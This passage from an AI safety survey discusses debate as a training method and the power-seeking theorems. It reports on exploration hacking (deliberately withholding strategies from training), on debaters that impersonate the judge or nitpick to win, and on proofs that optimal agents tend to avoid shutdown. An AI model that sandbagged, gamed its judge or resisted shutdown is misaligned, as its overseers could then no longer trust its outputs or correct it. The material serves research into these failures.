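| Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Analysis of how many harmful actions a disaster would need; security tests of the datacentre | The errors may be coordinated |

For the first claim, slowing progress shows only that training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater. There may be a much better strategy that neither has tried. Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a system deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

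One check they propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not exploration hacking. This is the same method as training a best response to estimate exploitability, and failing to find a strong response can be as misleading here as it was in the chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues.

To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that follows every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge evaluating each line. A company would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that those answers are mostly true. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, because debaters get more reward by learning to exploit them. Tests on mathematics could reveal some of these systematic mistakes, but judges may err differently on questions that nobody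 can check.

The last two claims allow for some errors. If the system takes 1,000 actions between training updates and 1% are wrong, it will make about ten errors. All ten might come from the same kind of task, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. The datacentre must then be secure enough that no ten actions could cause a disaster.

For important outputs such as a finished research paper, Buhl and colleagues suggest repeating the debate and accepting the paper only if it passes every time. A false paper with a 5% chance of passing one debate would pass three independent debates about once in 8,000 attempts. But repeating the debate doesn't help if the paper passes because all the judges share a bias. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

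### Experiments with trained debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the passages of each story that the debaters quoted. As training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

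Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time after hearing a single adviser argue for one answer, 75% after reading arguments for both answers by advisers who hadn't seen each other's case, and 77% after a debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from hearing both sides, and little from refutation, which is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy. Arnesen and colleagues also told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debaters learn to choose true answers.

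In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the debater choose which answer to defend. One network played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model judged whether her answer was correct. For comparison, they trained Alice without a critic. She soon learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions included text that impersonated the judge or Bob.

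With Bob as critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded her for matching the true answers. More importantly, her accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters when nobody has the true answers needed to decide when to stop training.

This result depended on limiting Bob's criticism to at most 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. He also learned to nitpick even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, since his reward depended only on Alice losing. With a judge like this, players can become less honest as they get closer to optimal play. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules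 restrict them.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the true verdict. He made slow progress, even though he could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. This result is evidence against the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least with this judge.

In the same experiment, Kenton and colleagues partly tested convergence by matching each version of Alice and Bob with opponents from slightly earlier or later in training. After about 40% of training, win rates were fairly stable and showed no clear cycles. This suggests a local equilibrium, but no version faced an opponent from much earlier or later in training, or one trained from scratch to beat it.

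Experiments with untrained debaters can't test convergence, but they show how reliable judges are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten people choosing the false statement. Hearing from a single adviser didn't help. Among language model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

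*When does debate help a weak judge?* found that debate about code and logic clearly beat a single adviser in three of five debater-judge pairings. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. A company would need to check for this advantage before relying on debate, and the check is hardest on questions whose answers nobody knows.

### The power-seeking theorem

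Alexander Turner and his co-authors proved the best-known theorem about power-seeking in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible reward. Turner and his co-authors define the *power* of a situation, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions.

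Suppose an agent can take outcome A at once or enter a corridor that leads to a choice between B and C. Each outcome has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The power of taking A is ½, the average of one such reward, and the power of the corridor is ⅔, the average of the better of two. The corridor is also the best choice two times in three, because any three different rewards can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and four of those give the highest reward to B or C. If A is being shut down and the corridor means staying switched on, an optimal agent avoids shutdown in those four cases.

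"Most" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards. This doesn't imply that developers will probably choose such rewards, and they could deliberately give A the highest one.

Having more options also doesn't guarantee that an optimal agent will want them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes an example in which one action leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, but the first isn't more likely to be optimal. To construct a similar case, suppose a large hall leads to A, B and C, and a shortcut leads only to B and C. The hall gives the agent more power, but an agent that prefers to get its reward sooner enters the hall only when A is best, which is one time in three.

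### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends part of the theory to agents that come within ε of the highest possible reward. If one action leads to more power than another for optimal agents, it also does so for ε-optimal agents, as long as ε is small enough relative to the difference in power. This result covers what agents could get after each action, not which action they would choose.

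In the corridor example, an agent that must come within 0.1 of the best reward has to enter the corridor in 57% of cases and take A in 24%. In the other 19%, either choice is good enough. With a tolerance of 0.2, the agent has to enter the corridor in only 47% of cases. If it took A whenever A was good enough, it would enter the corridor less than half the time, so even moderate errors can remove the tendency to enter the corridor.

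In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that optimality isn't essential. Their theorem covers *retargetable* decision-makers, which pursue different outcomes when someone changes their parameters. For example, an agent that always picks the outcome with the second-highest reward enters the corridor as often as an optimal agent does, because that outcome is B or C in four of the six arrangements. So does an agent that always picks the worst outcome. The result holds because the corridor has more outcomes, regardless of how well the agent chooses among them.

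This no longer requires perfect play, but it still relies on counting. Training favours parameters that earned reward on particular tasks, rather than picking them at random from all the possible rearrangements. Those parameters could make an agent accept shutdown far more often than the count implies.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed this in 2023 by considering every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assumed that the agent learns one of these goals and then must choose between shutting down and continuing in a new situation. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that it will probably avoid shutdown. The reasoning resembles the corridor example. If training doesn't determine the rewards in the new situation, continuing is better under more of the possible goals. The argument is much weaker if the agent has learned to accept shutdown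 in similar situations and carries this over to the new one.

Turner himself has since warned against using the theorem about optimal policies to predict what reinforcement learning will produce. He argues that reward is a signal that changes a network's weights, and that the trained network need not try to get it. If he is right, a small ε on the training tasks shows how much reward the agent collects there, but not whether it would enter the corridor somewhere new.
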